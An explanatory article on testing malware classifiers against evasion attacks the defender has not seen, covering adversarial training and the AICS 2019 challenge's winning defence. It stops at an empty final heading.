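# Evaluating malware classifiers against attacks the defender has not seen

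## Malware classifiers, evasion attacks and what each side knows

A malware classifier is a trained model that labels a program as malicious or benign, or assigns malware to a type. The older way of detecting malware was to extract a signature from each captured sample and search new files for it, which works only on malware that someone has already caught. Researchers and antivirus companies adopted trained models because they can also label files that nobody has seen before (Park and Yener, 2020, *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*).

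Malware authors use evasion attacks to get past classifiers. An evasion attack is a change, made to a malicious program after the classifier is trained, that keeps the program working but causes the classifier to mislabel it. The altered program is called an adversarial example. Defenders usually test their classifiers against evasion attacks they already know, often the same ones they trained on. An unseen attack is one whose method, permitted changes or examples the defender did not have when building the classifier. In a blind test, the organisers do not disclose any of the attacks before the defender submits the classifier.

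### From program to feature vector

A classifier takes in a fixed-length list of numbers called a feature vector. Static analysis computes these numbers from the file without running it. The feature set that Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) released with *EMBER2024*, a dataset of 3.2 million files, turns a Windows program into 2,568 numbers. They include the file's size, a count of each byte value, matches for 76 text patterns, fields from the headers that tell Windows how to load the program, details of its digital signature, and 88 features for errors and warnings from parsing the file. Drebin, an Android detector whose features have become a standard in research, uses simpler features. Each is 1 or 0, depending on whether the app has a particular item, such as a permission, a network address or a call to an operating system function (an API call).

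Dynamic analysis, as *FDM* (2026) defines it, runs the program in a debugger or a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and records its network activity, memory use and interactions with other programs. This captures behaviour directly, but sandbox runs are short, and according to *Behavior-Centric Malware Classification with Fine-Grained Malicious Logic Localization* (2026), they may miss behaviour that appears only under specific conditions. Detectors trained on sandbox recordings also perform far worse on real users' machines, according to *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024). In *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023), static features gave higher accuracy than dynamic ones, and combining the two helped only marginally, though dynamic features can make a model harder to fool with obfuscation aimed at static analysis.

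### Labels and error counts

The classifier maps vectors to labels. It computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. If there are only two classes, it instead computes one score for maliciousness and flags every file above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more malware but also raises more false alarms.

Suppose a test holds 1,000 benign programs and 100 malicious ones, and the classifier flags 10 of the benign and 80 of the malicious. The false positive rate, the share of benign programs flagged, is 1%. The true positive rate (also called recall), the share of malicious programs flagged, is 80%. Precision is the share of flagged programs that really are malicious, here 80 out of 90, or 89%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

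$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 80}{2 \times 80 + 10 + 20} \approx 84\%$$

where 10 is the number of false alarms and 20 the number of misses. Contests that ask for the type of malware often average F1 over the types, which gives macro F1.

The evasion rate is the share of malicious samples that the classifier labels benign, so it is 20% before any attack. If an attacker then alters the 80 detected programs and 60 of them evade detection, the evasion rate becomes 80% of all 100 malicious samples, or 75% of the 80 that the classifier originally detected. Published figures differ in which total they use. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a study of a learned attack on Android detectors, counts only malware that all the target detectors caught beforehand. F1 in the example falls to 31%, while the false positive rate stays at 1% because the benign files are unchanged.

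F1 also depends on the ratio of malicious to benign programs in the test set. With 100 benign programs instead of 1,000 and the same true and false positive rates, the F1 before the attack would have been 88%. The true positive rate does not depend on this ratio, so it is easier to compare between tests, provided that the false positive rate is reported with it. On the EMBER2024 test set, an untuned classifier reached a true positive rate of 94.48% at a false positive rate of 1%. Because the test set is large and half of it is benign, these rates amount to roughly 3,000 false alarms and 17,000 missed malicious files.

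### What an attacker may change

An attacker can change malware only in ways that keep it working. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines a program's manipulation set as the changes that preserve its malicious function, written $\mathcal{M}_x$ for a program with feature vector $x$. An attack succeeds if some change $\delta$ in that set gives a vector $x' = x + \delta$ that the classifier mislabels. Programs are harder to alter safely than images. Park and Yener explain that changing one byte of a program's code can produce a bad instruction and a file that no longer works, whereas any pixel in an image can be made slightly lighter or darker without changing what the picture shows.

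The classifier reads vectors, but the attacker has to deliver a file. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains the vectors, from the problem space, which contains the programs. A feature mapping $\varphi$ converts a program $z$ to its vector, $\varphi(z) = x$. This mapping is easy to compute, but for software it generally has no inverse. An attacker who can see inside the classifier can work out how the vector should change, but may then find that no working program maps to the new vector.

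If a classifier counts single API calls and pairs of consecutive calls, a vector that records the pair "open, send" but no call to "send" is impossible, because no sequence of calls could produce it. Other vectors can be produced by real programs, but not by any that does what the original malware did. Changing a program also tends to add features the attacker didn't intend. A new API call needs valid parameters and imported libraries, and these may switch on features of their own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features, $\eta$. An attacker who aimed for $x + \delta$ therefore ends up with $x + \delta + \eta$, and $\eta$ can push the score in either direction.

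"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" sets four requirements for a realistic attack: the attacker must have the means to make the change, the program must keep its function, it must look plausible to a human analyst, and the change must survive routine cleaning such as the removal of dead code. The paper also proves that a successful attack in the feature space (the vectors the classifier reads) is necessary but not sufficient for one in the problem space (the programs themselves). A test that alters only vectors can therefore include attacks that nobody could carry out.

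It is less clear how much the gap between the two spaces matters in practice. *PAD* (2023) reports preliminary experiments in which side-effect features did not notably weaken attacks in a refined version of the Drebin feature space. Pierazzi and colleagues themselves, using 170,000 Android apps, generated working evasive apps in a few minutes each. For Android, at least, the gap seems to inconvenience attackers rather than stop them.

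### Adversarial training

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the defender trains the classifier on examples that a simulated attacker has altered so as to raise its error. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, took the method over from image recognition and wrote it for malware as

$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\bar{x} \in S(x)} L(\theta, \bar{x}, y) \right]$$

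Here $x$ is a program's feature vector and $y$ is its true label, 0 for benign and 1 for malicious. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of programs, and $\theta$ denotes the classifier's parameters. The loss $L$ grows as the classifier's output moves away from the true label. $S(x)$ is the set of vectors that the attacker can reach from $x$ while preserving the program's function, and $\bar{x}$ is any one of them.

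The formula reads from the inside out. The maximum picks the altered version of a program that the classifier handles worst. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst case over programs, and the minimum chooses the parameters $\theta^*$ that make the average as small as possible. Training alternates between searching for versions of the malicious programs in a batch that the classifier handles badly and adjusting the parameters to handle them better. Benign programs go in unaltered because their developers don't want them flagged.

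The defender uses what it knows about the attack to define the set $S(x)$. Al-Dujaili and colleagues allow the attacker only to change 0s to 1s, so a program with $k$ of $m$ features present has $2^{m-k}$ versions, including the original. With 10,000 features, 100 of them present, that is $2^{9900}$ versions, too many to train on. The defender has to approximate the maximum with a search method. Knowledge of the attack also matters in this search, because a defender with the right set may still train on an unrepresentative part of it.

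A defender who does not know the manipulation set cannot define $S(x)$. For that case, Li and colleagues propose adversarial regularisation, which trains on slightly altered vectors whether or not the alterations would preserve the malware's function. This keeps small changes to the vector from affecting the label much, but an attacker can make a larger change by adding dozens of features at once.

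Adversarial training also has drawbacks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists lower accuracy on unaltered data and the resources needed to generate examples throughout training. When McFadden and colleagues hardened seven Android detectors with their own attack, the detectors' average F1 for the first month after training was 74.8%, compared with 80.4% without hardening.

### A toy example with five features

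Al-Dujaili and colleagues illustrate their set with three binary features. Adding two more is enough to show what happens when the attacker leaves the set. Let the five features be (1) sends text messages, (2) contains a readable network address, (3) has a settings screen, (4) uses a common advertising library, and (5) uses the camera. A piece of malware has the vector 1,1,0,0,0, a benign messaging app has 1,0,1,1,0, and a benign browser has 0,1,1,0,1.

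Ordinary training produces a classifier that adds 2 points for each of the first two features, subtracts 1 point for each of the others, and flags any program with at least 2 points. The defender then trains against an attacker who can add features. For the malware, $S(x)$ contains $2^3 = 8$ vectors, and the worst one for the classifier has all three features added. The hardened classifier gives no points for features 3 to 5 and raises the threshold to 3 points so that it doesn't flag the messaging app or the browser.

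| Program | Vector | Ordinary classifier (flags at 2) | Hardened classifier (flags at 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, unaltered | 1,1,0,0,0 | 4, flagged | 4, flagged |
| Malware, three features added | 1,1,1,1,1 | 1, missed | 4, flagged |
| Malware, address removed | 1,0,0,0,0 | 2, flagged | 2, missed |
| Benign messaging app | 1,0,1,1,0 | 0, passed | 2, passed |
| Benign browser | 0,1,1,0,1 | 0, passed | 2, passed |

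All eight versions in $S(x)$ now score 4, so a test with the known attack gives a perfect result. The attacker then rewrites the program so that the address no longer appears in the file as readable text. The new vector lies outside $S(x)$, and the hardened classifier misses it, although the ordinary one would have caught it.

If the defender added this removal to the set, $S(x)$ would grow to 16 vectors, including 1,0,1,1,0, the vector of the messaging app. No classifier that reads only these five features can label both programs correctly. Guarding against every conceivable change therefore doesn't solve the problem either, at least with a given set of features.

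Researchers often leave out removals for a practical reason. Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search* that the contest's organisers allowed only additions because they assumed no access to source code, and without it nobody could check whether deleting a function call had broken the malware. This restriction keeps the adversarial examples plausible, but it doesn't apply to malware authors, who have the source code.

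### What the attacker knows and what the defender knows

The terms white-box, grey-box and black-box describe how much the attacker knows about the defence. In NIST's definitions, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and model architecture. A black-box attacker has minimal or no knowledge and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box covers everything between, such as an attacker who knows which features the classifier uses but not its parameters. NIST classes adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs after studying a particular defence, as white-box.

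None of these terms describes what the defender knew of the attack. A defender may have trained on a black-box attack, for example. *Phantomware* (2026) objects that EXE-scanner, an earlier defence, was evaluated on adversarial examples from the same attacks that had supplied its training set, so its strength against other attacks remains unclear. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, formally separates the learner's knowledge from the attacker's by giving each a "knowledge set".

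Combining the two questions gives four kinds of test. The AICS 2019 challenge, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory organised and Li and colleagues won, is in the bottom right cell.

| | Defender had information on the attack | Defender lacked the attack, or part of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker knows the defence** | Li and colleagues, white-box attacks on Drebin data: 89.14% accuracy | McFadden and colleagues, white-box attacker with changes withheld from training: attack success rises from 8.7% to 91.3% |
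| **Attacker knows the defence partly or not at all** | Li and colleagues, grey-box attacks on Drebin data: 98.49% accuracy | AICS 2019 challenge, entry of Li and colleagues: 76.02% accuracy on the adversarial examples |

Li and colleagues take the drop from 98.49% to 76.02% as a sign of how much knowing the attack matters. The comparison is suggestive at best, because other differences could account for part of the drop. The Drebin data are Android apps with named features, the contest data were Windows programs with anonymised ones, and the attacks differed too. The top right cell is better controlled, because the detectors and the data stay the same while the attacker's options grow.

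Some tests don't fit neatly into either column. In the contest that Verwer and colleagues describe, neither side knew the other's method, but both knew that only additions were allowed, so the defenders knew a great deal about $S(x)$. It is disputed whether defenders outside the laboratory know as little as those in the right-hand column.

### Grades of "unseen"

The phrase "unforeseen attack" goes back to Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, who tested image classifiers on kinds of distortion absent from their training. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, then gave the idea a definition. Let $S$ be the set of changes the defender trains against and $T$ the set the attacker uses. The attacker is foreseen if $T$ lies within $S$, and unforeseen if $T$ contains all of $S$ and more. The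 difference between the loss the defender measures in training, $\hat{L}_S$, and the loss the attacker finally causes, $L_T$, splits in two:

$$L_T - \hat{L}_S = (L_T - L_S) + (L_S - \hat{L}_S)$$

The last bracket is the loss from meeting new programs under the old set of changes, and the one before it is the loss from meeting new changes. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, separate the type of an attack from its strength, and both from the procedure that searches for a successful example. They also treat each side's knowledge as growing over time, so "unseen" always means unseen at a certain date. These distinctions make it possible to grade how novel a test is, roughly from weak to strong.

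The weakest grade is a new sample, meaning a file that was not in the training set but resembles files that were. Most of the EMBER2024 test set consists of such files. The test files first appeared one to twelve weeks after the last training file. The classifier's area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance across all thresholds, was 0.9971 out of a possible 1.

Malware from a new family is harder to detect. Joyce and colleagues picked out 2,709 test files from 75 families that were absent from training, and the score fell to 0.8992. Part of the drop occurred because the test also included 303,000 benign files, and precision falls when malware is rare. The experimenters did not alter the files to fool the classifier in either case.

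The next case is a stronger version of a known attack, in which the attacker makes a type of change the defender has seen, but more of it. In the toy example, the defender trains on malware with one added feature and the attacker adds three.

The attacker may also use the same changes but search through them in a new way. McFadden and colleagues tested this with two attacks that draw on the same set of changes: APG, which builds each evasive sample greedily, and REPLICANT, which learns a general policy for choosing changes. They trained one group of detectors against each attack. The detectors trained on APG missed 35.6% of APG's samples but 62.4% of REPLICANT's. Those trained on REPLICANT missed 9.9% of its samples and 16.3% of APG's. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to APG's repeated use of a small part of the available changes, which means that training against it doesn't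 protect detectors from the rest. These figures are averages, and the detectors differed widely. For a random forest (a classifier built from many decision trees) trained on APG, switching the attack to REPLICANT raised attack success from 7.8% to 77.4%.

The strongest grade of novelty is a new kind of change. McFadden and colleagues approached this by training detectors with half of the available changes, then giving the attacker the rest in steps. Against detectors trained on REPLICANT, the same attack's success rate rose from 8.7% with the familiar half to 91.3% with the full set. Against those trained on APG, it rose from 49.5% to 96.1%, so REPLICANT training kept an advantage of about five points. Even this novelty was mild, because every withheld change still inserted a code fragment from a benign app and none removed anything. Training had already included the same operation with different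 fragments.

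## A test set of undisclosed attacks: the AICS 2019 challenge

McFadden and colleagues both designed the attack in their experiments and decided which changes to withhold from the detectors. In a contest, different people can design the attack and the defence. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, ran one for AICS 2019 (Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Security), a workshop at the AAAI-19 conference in January 2019. West Virginia University's notice *WVU researcher named Challenge Problem Winner in Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Security* (2018) gives the challenge's title as "Malware Classification Under Adversarial Conditions".

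### The data and the rules

Each team received 12,536 labelled training samples, which the organisers said contained no attacks. The test set held 3,133 unlabelled samples, some of them altered. (West Virginia University gives 15,670 training samples, one more than the two sets combined.) The organisers did not disclose the attack methods, the manipulation set or which samples were altered. The University of Texas at San Antonio (UTSA, 2019), whose professor Shouhuai Xu led the winning team, reports that teams had the test data for one week. Teams submitted a predicted type for every sample, and the organisers calculated the scores.

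All the samples were malware, and the task was to sort them into five types: viruses, worms, trojans, adware and packed malware, which hides its code by compressing or encrypting it. Devine and Bastian, in *An Adversarial Training Based Machine Learning Approach to Malware Classification*, used the same training data and list its assumptions that each sample has a single unambiguous type and that the five types cover every sample. They also point out that real malware may show traits of several types at once. For example, a packed worm would fit two of the five.

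Because the data included no benign programs, the challenge could not measure how often altered malware passes as harmless, or how often a classifier flags harmless software. An attack succeeded if, for example, the classifier labelled a virus as adware, even though an antivirus product would still have blocked it. The scores below therefore can't be converted into evasion rates.

The organisers had run each program on a Windows virtual machine and recorded its API calls. The features count single calls and runs of two or three consecutive calls, labelled with codes that hide which calls they are. There are 106,428 features, more than eight for every training sample, so a classifier could easily overfit even without an attack.

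More than 300 participants tried to download and classify the data, according to UTSA. William Streilein of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, who chaired the challenge, said the event was in its third year but had not dealt with adversarial learning before. He also said Xu "had the highest score in the challenge". Neither the university's announcement nor the winners' two papers include any other team's score, so they don't show how far ahead the winning entry was. They also don't show how many of the 300 participants submitted results.

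### How the score works

The organisers computed macro F1 twice, once on the unaltered test samples ($a_1$) and once on the altered ones ($a_2$), and took the harmonic mean of the two:

$$H = \frac{2\,a_1 a_2}{a_1 + a_2}$$

The best classifier that Li and colleagues examined after the contest had a macro F1 of 88.58% on unaltered samples and 62.95% on altered ones, which gives

$$H = \frac{2 \times 88.58 \times 62.95}{88.58 + 62.95} \approx 73.60$$

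An ordinary average would have been 75.77%. The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a team could not make up for very poor results under attack by doing very well on unaltered malware. Near these values, one more point on the altered samples adds about 0.68 to the score and one more on the unaltered samples adds about 0.35, so a defence that loses a point on unaltered samples to gain one on altered samples scores higher overall.

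Li and colleagues report the same 73.60% for the winning entry. Their two figures for it, 88.30% and 63.0%, give about 73.5%, and rounding doesn't fully explain the difference. One of the numbers is probably slightly off, but the discrepancy matters little.

The choice of macro F1 matters more. The largest of the five classes has 8,678 training samples, or 69% of the total, and the smallest has 512, or 4%. Suppose the test set has the same proportions and a lazy classifier assigns every sample to the largest class. Its accuracy is 69%. On the largest class its precision is 0.692 and its recall is 1. On the other four classes F1 is 0, so

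$$\text{macro } F_1 = \frac{1}{5}\left(\frac{2 \times 0.692 \times 1}{0.692 + 1} + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0\right) \approx 0.16$$

A score of 16% describes that classifier much better than 69% does, but small classes make macro F1 noisy. With the same proportions, the smallest class would have only about 128 test samples, altered and unaltered together, yet it determines a fifth of each macro F1.

### The winning defence

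Deqiang Li, Qianmu Li, Yanfang Ye and Shouhuai Xu won the challenge by combining the votes of ten small neural networks. They described the entry in *Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples* (2018), written before they knew their score, and more fully in a 2020 paper. Without the manipulation set, they could not simulate the organisers' attack, so they looked for defences that might help against almost any alteration.

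To address the uneven class sizes, they first oversampled the small classes by copying randomly chosen samples. Then they binarised the inputs, replacing each feature's count with 0 if it fell below a threshold and 1 otherwise. The 2018 paper suggests using the feature's median value as the threshold. After this step, an attacker can only flip features between 0 and 1, and so gains no more by making a program repeat a call 500 times than by repeating it just often enough to cross the threshold.

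The main component was adversarial regularisation. For each training sample, the team added random noise and then ran 55 steps of a search for changes that raised the network's loss. They repeated this from several random starting points, kept the version with the highest loss, and trained the network on both it and the original. They could not check whether a changed vector still described working malware, because they had no programs and did not know what the features meant.

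The reasoning behind this step uses an approximation that holds for small changes:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \eta} L(x + \delta, y) \approx L(x, y) + \eta\, \|\nabla L(x, y)\|_*$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the vector $x$, and $\eta$ is the size of the largest change the defender considers. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L$, measures how steeply the loss rises as the features change, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ measures the gradient's size. If training makes the left side small, the gradient must be small too, so no small change to $x$ can raise the loss much.

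Li and colleagues also argue that they could ignore the attacker's method. An attacker who does not know the network can do no more damage than one who knows everything about it, if both make changes of the same size. A network that withstands the worst change of size $\eta$ therefore withstands all others of that size. This argument covers an unknown search method, at least if the defender's own search comes close to the worst case. It doesn't cover an unknown manipulation set, which may allow larger changes. Li and colleagues call that gap in the defender's knowledge a fundamental barrier.

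Some of the networks also contained a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct an original vector from a corrupted one. It first compresses the corrupted vector into a short code, which the classifier uses instead of the raw features. The team hoped the code would preserve information about the malware's behaviour and discard whatever an attacker had added. This only makes sense if the corrupted and original vectors describe the same behaviour. The team's simulated changes did not guarantee that, so they left the autoencoders out of some networks. Four of the ten networks had autoencoders according to the 2020 paper, but the 2018 paper gives the number as six.

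Finally, each network received a random half of the features, so altering any one feature would affect only about five of the ten networks. To classify a sample, the team averaged the ten networks' probabilities for each type and chose the type with the highest average. They expected that an attack that fooled one network would often fail on others.

### What the labels revealed

Before the organisers released the labels, the team could learn little about its entry beyond the number of samples it had put in each class. It assigned 2,245 of the 3,133 test samples (72%) to the largest class and 89 (3%) to the smallest, compared with 69% and 4% in the training data. The alterations may have caused malware from the small classes to be classified as the large one, or the test set may have had different class proportions from the training data.

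With the labels in hand, Li and colleagues trained several simpler classifiers and scored them in the organisers' way.

| Classifier | Macro F1, unaltered | Macro F1, altered | Accuracy, altered | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 88.91% | 35.00% | 63.46% | 50.23% |
| Binarised inputs | 87.99% | 35.47% | 63.79% | 50.56% |
| Adversarial regularisation | 87.98% | 58.93% | 72.02% | 70.58% |
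| Binarised inputs and regularisation | 87.87% | 59.87% | 75.22% | 71.22% |
| Five networks with both | 88.58% | 62.95% | 76.02% | 73.60% |

The attacks lowered the undefended network's macro F1 by 54 points. Its accuracy on altered samples was 63.46%. Always guessing the largest class would have scored higher if the altered samples were distributed like the training data.

Adversarial regularisation recovered 24 of those points and lowered the score on unaltered malware by about one point. This is good evidence that a defender can prepare for attacks without having seen them, because the organisers made the altered samples without knowing the defence. Binarising the inputs had almost no effect by itself and added about one point when combined with regularisation. Combining five networks added another three points. The best of these classifiers still scored 26 points lower on altered samples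 than on unaltered ones.

None of the classifiers in the table has an autoencoder, yet the five-network ensemble matched the score of the contest entry, which had ten networks, some with autoencoders. There is no sign in these data that the autoencoders helped, but the comparison doesn't rule it out, because the two ensembles also differ in other ways.

The table is also less blind than the contest was. The team trained these classifiers after the labels were public, and it used the labels to compare settings. One setting was the maximum share of features that the random noise could change before each search. Li and colleagues tried five values, without oversampling:

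| Maximum noise | Macro F1, unaltered | Macro F1, altered |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.43% | 49.87% |
| 0.1% | 88.10% | 50.52% |
| 1% | 89.14% | 55.98% |
| 10% | 88.46% | 56.22% |
| 20% | 88.14% | 51.23% |

The five results lie within about one point of each other on unaltered samples but differ by more than six points on altered ones, so a team that had only unaltered malware to test on could not have told a good setting from a bad one. The classifiers in the first table use 10%, the value that did best on the altered samples, which may make their scores slightly too high. The same applies to the 76.02% accuracy that Li and colleagues compare with their results on the Drebin data, since it also comes from this later ensemble, but not to the contest entry's own score.

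Cross-validation, in which the team repeatedly held out a fifth of the training data for testing, also showed almost no effect from oversampling. Copying samples until each small class reached 30% of the size of the largest left macro F1 nearly unchanged, at 85.47% with oversampling and 85.52% without. Under attack, oversampling raised the regularised network's macro F1 from 56.22% to 58.93% but lowered its accuracy on the same altered samples from 77.11% to 72.02%, so whether it helped depends on the organisers' choice of measure.

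### Overfitting to simulated attacks

Li and colleagues also tracked the loss of a regularised network during training. After about ten epochs (passes through the training data), the loss on the altered test samples began to rise sharply, while the loss on the unaltered test samples hardly changed until about the hundredth epoch.

Their explanation is that the network memorises the perturbations its own simulated attacker produces. This is plausible because the simulated attacker runs the same search on the same 12,536 samples in every epoch, and its changes presumably have something in common. The network can lower its training loss by learning to recognise those changes, but that does not help against an attacker who makes different ones. McFadden and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why the detectors they had trained on APG were weak.

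The usual remedy for overfitting is to stop training when the loss on held-out data starts to rise. Here the held-out data would have been unaltered malware, and the loss on it would have started to rise about 90 epochs too late. Holding out simulated attacks might not have worked either, since they would have come from the same search that the network had learned to recognise.

It is less clear how much the overfitting lowered the team's score. The loss also grows when a network becomes more confident in answers that were already wrong, which doesn't change F1. Li and colleagues trained the classifiers in the first table for 30 epochs, well past the turning point, and don't report how stopping at ten would have changed macro F1. They suggest that methods that learn without labels might avoid the problem, but didn't test any on the challenge data.

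### Other teams and the same training data

Other researchers published work using the challenge's training data, but not scores on its hidden test. In *Securing Malware Cognitive Systems against Adversarial Attacks*, Ji, Bowman and Huang built DeepArmour, in which a random forest, a neural network and a classifier that represents API calls as a graph vote on the malware type. To test it, they made 1,929 altered vectors with a white-box attack on the neural network. The attack cut that network's accuracy from 98.1% to 11.8%, while the three classifiers together still reached 67.5%. Because the attack targeted only one of the three, the vote had an advantage it would not have against an attacker who targeted them all.

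Ji and colleagues then added a tenth of the altered vectors, about 193, to the training data. The neural network's accuracy on the remaining altered vectors rose to 79.3%. A couple of hundred labelled examples of an attack can evidently help a defender a great deal, at least when the other examples look the same. The AICS teams had no labelled examples of the attacks, and their test set mixed several attack methods.

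Devine and Bastian altered the training data instead. They changed a random 20% of the features in each training sample, or a random 20% of the labels, and tested ten standard classifiers and various combinations of them on unaltered held-out samples. Their best combination scored 92.7% after training on clean data, 92.6% after training on altered features and 91.8% after training on altered labels. This test measures how well a classifier performs after training on noisy data. It provides little evidence about resistance to altered malware, because the test samples included none.

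Results that teams compute themselves are also hard to compare, even without an attack. Ji and colleagues' random forest reached 98.9% accuracy, while Devine and Bastian's, which used features compressed into 100 numbers, reached 92.9%. Neural networks with two layers of 160 neurons reached 98.1% for Ji and colleagues and 93.2% for Li and colleagues. All four figures come from the same 12,536 samples. Differences of five or six points between papers therefore don't show that one defence is better than another. A common hidden test with one scorer could have shown which was better if the organisers had published the scores with their ranking.

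### How far one fixed test set goes

The winners still did not know the organisers' attacks when they wrote their 2020 paper, which limits what anyone can learn from their score. The organisers used various attack methods, so a macro F1 of about 63% could mean that every method worked some of the time, or that one nearly always worked and the others nearly always failed. A defender would respond differently in each case, but the released labels don't distinguish between them.

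The altered samples also may not correspond to programs that could exist. The first version of the test set contained negative values for some features, and since a program can't make a call fewer than zero times, the organisers must have altered at least some of the vectors directly. They replaced that version, but a vector without negative values could still be impossible, because its counts of single calls and of runs of calls could contradict each other. If many of the altered samples were impossible, the test may have been harder than a real attack in some respects.

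In another respect it was easier, because the organisers fixed their attacks without knowing the entries, and nobody got a second attempt after seeing the winning defence. Real attackers can often try again, although Xu called the challenge "as realistic as what a cyber defender would encounter in the wild". An adaptive attack would probably have pushed the score below 63%, but we can't tell from this test by how much.

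The test set also lost its main advantage when the organisers published the labels, because anyone can now tune a new defence on the altered samples, as the winners did with the noise level. A later score above 73.60% would therefore not be comparable with the contest score.

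## Anonymised features: what they withhold and what they still reveal

The organisers of the AICS 2019 challenge anonymised the features but used the same code for the same API call throughout. Teams could therefore check a sample for contradictory counts without knowing what the counts measured.

### The format of the data

Each code is an integer. In Devine and Bastian's example, the column "27;9;150" counts how often a program made call 27, then call 9, then call 150. The number 27 stands for the same call in every column. The malware types also have codes, from 0 to 4.

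Ji and colleagues counted 1,111 different calls. These could form about 1.2 million pairs and 1.4 billion triples, but the data have only 106,428 columns in all. For any one program, most of these columns contain zero. The training file lists only the non-zero counts, of which there are 6,317,199, or about 504 per sample. (Devine and Bastian also give 6,317,199 as the number of columns, which contradicts their own description of the file.)

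### One inserted call changes nine columns

Suppose a program makes the calls 27, 9, 150, 31, and someone inserts call 58 after call 9. The sequence becomes 27, 9, 58, 150, 31.

| | Counts of 1 before | Counts of 1 after | Columns that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single calls | 27, 9, 150, 31 | 27, 9, 58, 150, 31 | 58 rises |
| Pairs | 27;9, 9;150, 150;31 | 27;9, 9;58, 58;150, 150;31 | 9;150 falls; 9;58 and 58;150 rise |
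| Triples | 27;9;150, 9;150;31 | 27;9;58, 9;58;150, 58;150;31 | 27;9;150 and 9;150;31 fall; 27;9;58, 9;58;150 and 58;150;31 rise |

Six columns rise and three fall, although the change only added to the program. A defender who trained only on vectors with raised counts, as is common with simpler features, would therefore not simulate an inserted call correctly.

### Using the codes without the names

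The counts also have to agree with each other. Every call except the last is followed by another call, so the pairs that begin with call $a$ must add up to the number of times the program made call $a$:

$$\sum_b n_{a;b} = n_a - \ell_a$$

Here $n_a$ is the count of call $a$, $n_{a;b}$ is the count of the pair $a;b$, and $\ell_a$ is 1 if $a$ is the last call in the recording and 0 otherwise. If an attacker raises the count in column 58 and leaves the pairs alone, the vector describes a call with nothing before or after it. A defender can see that this is impossible, even without knowing whether call 58 opens a file or reads the clock.

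In practice the check is less exact, because most possible pairs have no column. An inserted call may create a pair that the data don't record, which makes the sum too low even though the call is real. A defender could measure how large such gaps are in the unaltered training samples and treat larger ones as suspicious. A pair can also never occur more often than either of its calls, and this stricter rule holds even when other pairs are missing from the data.

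Li and colleagues, the winning team, point out that an attacker who inserts a call must change several related features, but the search that produced their training examples had no rule to keep those features consistent. Their ensemble was also poorly suited to learning such a rule, since each network received a random half of the features. A triple of three different calls is tied to two pairs and three single calls, and a given network had all six features only about one time in 64.

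Ji and colleagues made more use of the structure. They turned each sample into a graph, with calls as points and pairs as arrows between them, and trained a classifier on the graphs. This classifier was 90% accurate on unaltered malware and 66% accurate on the vectors they had altered to fool their neural network. The neural network was only 12% accurate on those vectors.

Of the 1,929 altered vectors, 1,303 belonged to one malware type, so always guessing that type would have scored 67.5%. That is slightly more than the graph classifier scored and the same as DeepArmour's three-way vote. The vote's reported F1 score, 0.8063, is exactly what constant guessing would give for that type, so the vote may have put every altered vector in it. The study shows that a classifier can use the codes' structure, but the apparently large gain in robustness is weak evidence that doing so helps against attacks.

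### What a defender loses

Without feature names, a defender sees only changes to numbered columns and can't judge which ones would leave a program working. For example, inserting a call that reads the clock usually does no harm, while removing the call that writes a stolen file to disk could defeat the malware's purpose.

Anonymised features also prevent the defender from using expert knowledge. Windows offers many functions in two versions that differ only in text encoding, and an analyst who saw their names could merge the columns. When codes replace the names, the defender can only notice that two calls tend to appear in similar places. The labels are coded too, so knowing that worms spread over networks doesn't help, because the defender can't tell which calls use the network or which label means "worm".

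Feature names alone would not have let teams build realistic altered samples. They would also have needed the programs, so that they could change one, run it again and record the new calls. Ji and colleagues had neither the programs nor the names, and they made their altered vectors by changing counts directly, keeping each count a non-negative whole number. The winners also could not check whether their training perturbations preserved the programs' function.

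An experiment by Li and colleagues on Android apps suggests how much this matters. The features had names, so the team could work out which ones an attacker could add or hide (the manipulation set). They trained one network on changes from this set and another with adversarial regularisation, which doesn't use it. Averaged over the same eleven grey-box attacks, the first network detected 96.9% of the altered malware and the second 69.0%. Against one attack that only adds features, they detected 97% and 12%. The two networks also differed in the settings of the training search, so knowledge of the manipulation set may not explain the whole gap, but this comparison is much closer than the one between the Android data and the contest.

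Because the team had the apps, they could also test whether altered malware still ran. They tried ten samples in an emulator. Eight ran before the changes, and three of those eight stopped working afterwards. Ten samples are too few to estimate a reliable failure rate, but the result suggests that careful reasoning about named features doesn't guarantee a working program.

Training examples don't have to be realistic to be useful. In the AICS experiments after the contest, the best noise setting allowed random changes to up to 10% of the columns, or about 10,600. The average training sample has only about 504 non-zero columns, so some of these vectors can't have resembled any real program. Regularisation with this noise still greatly improved the score on the hidden attacks.

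### Leaks in the test data

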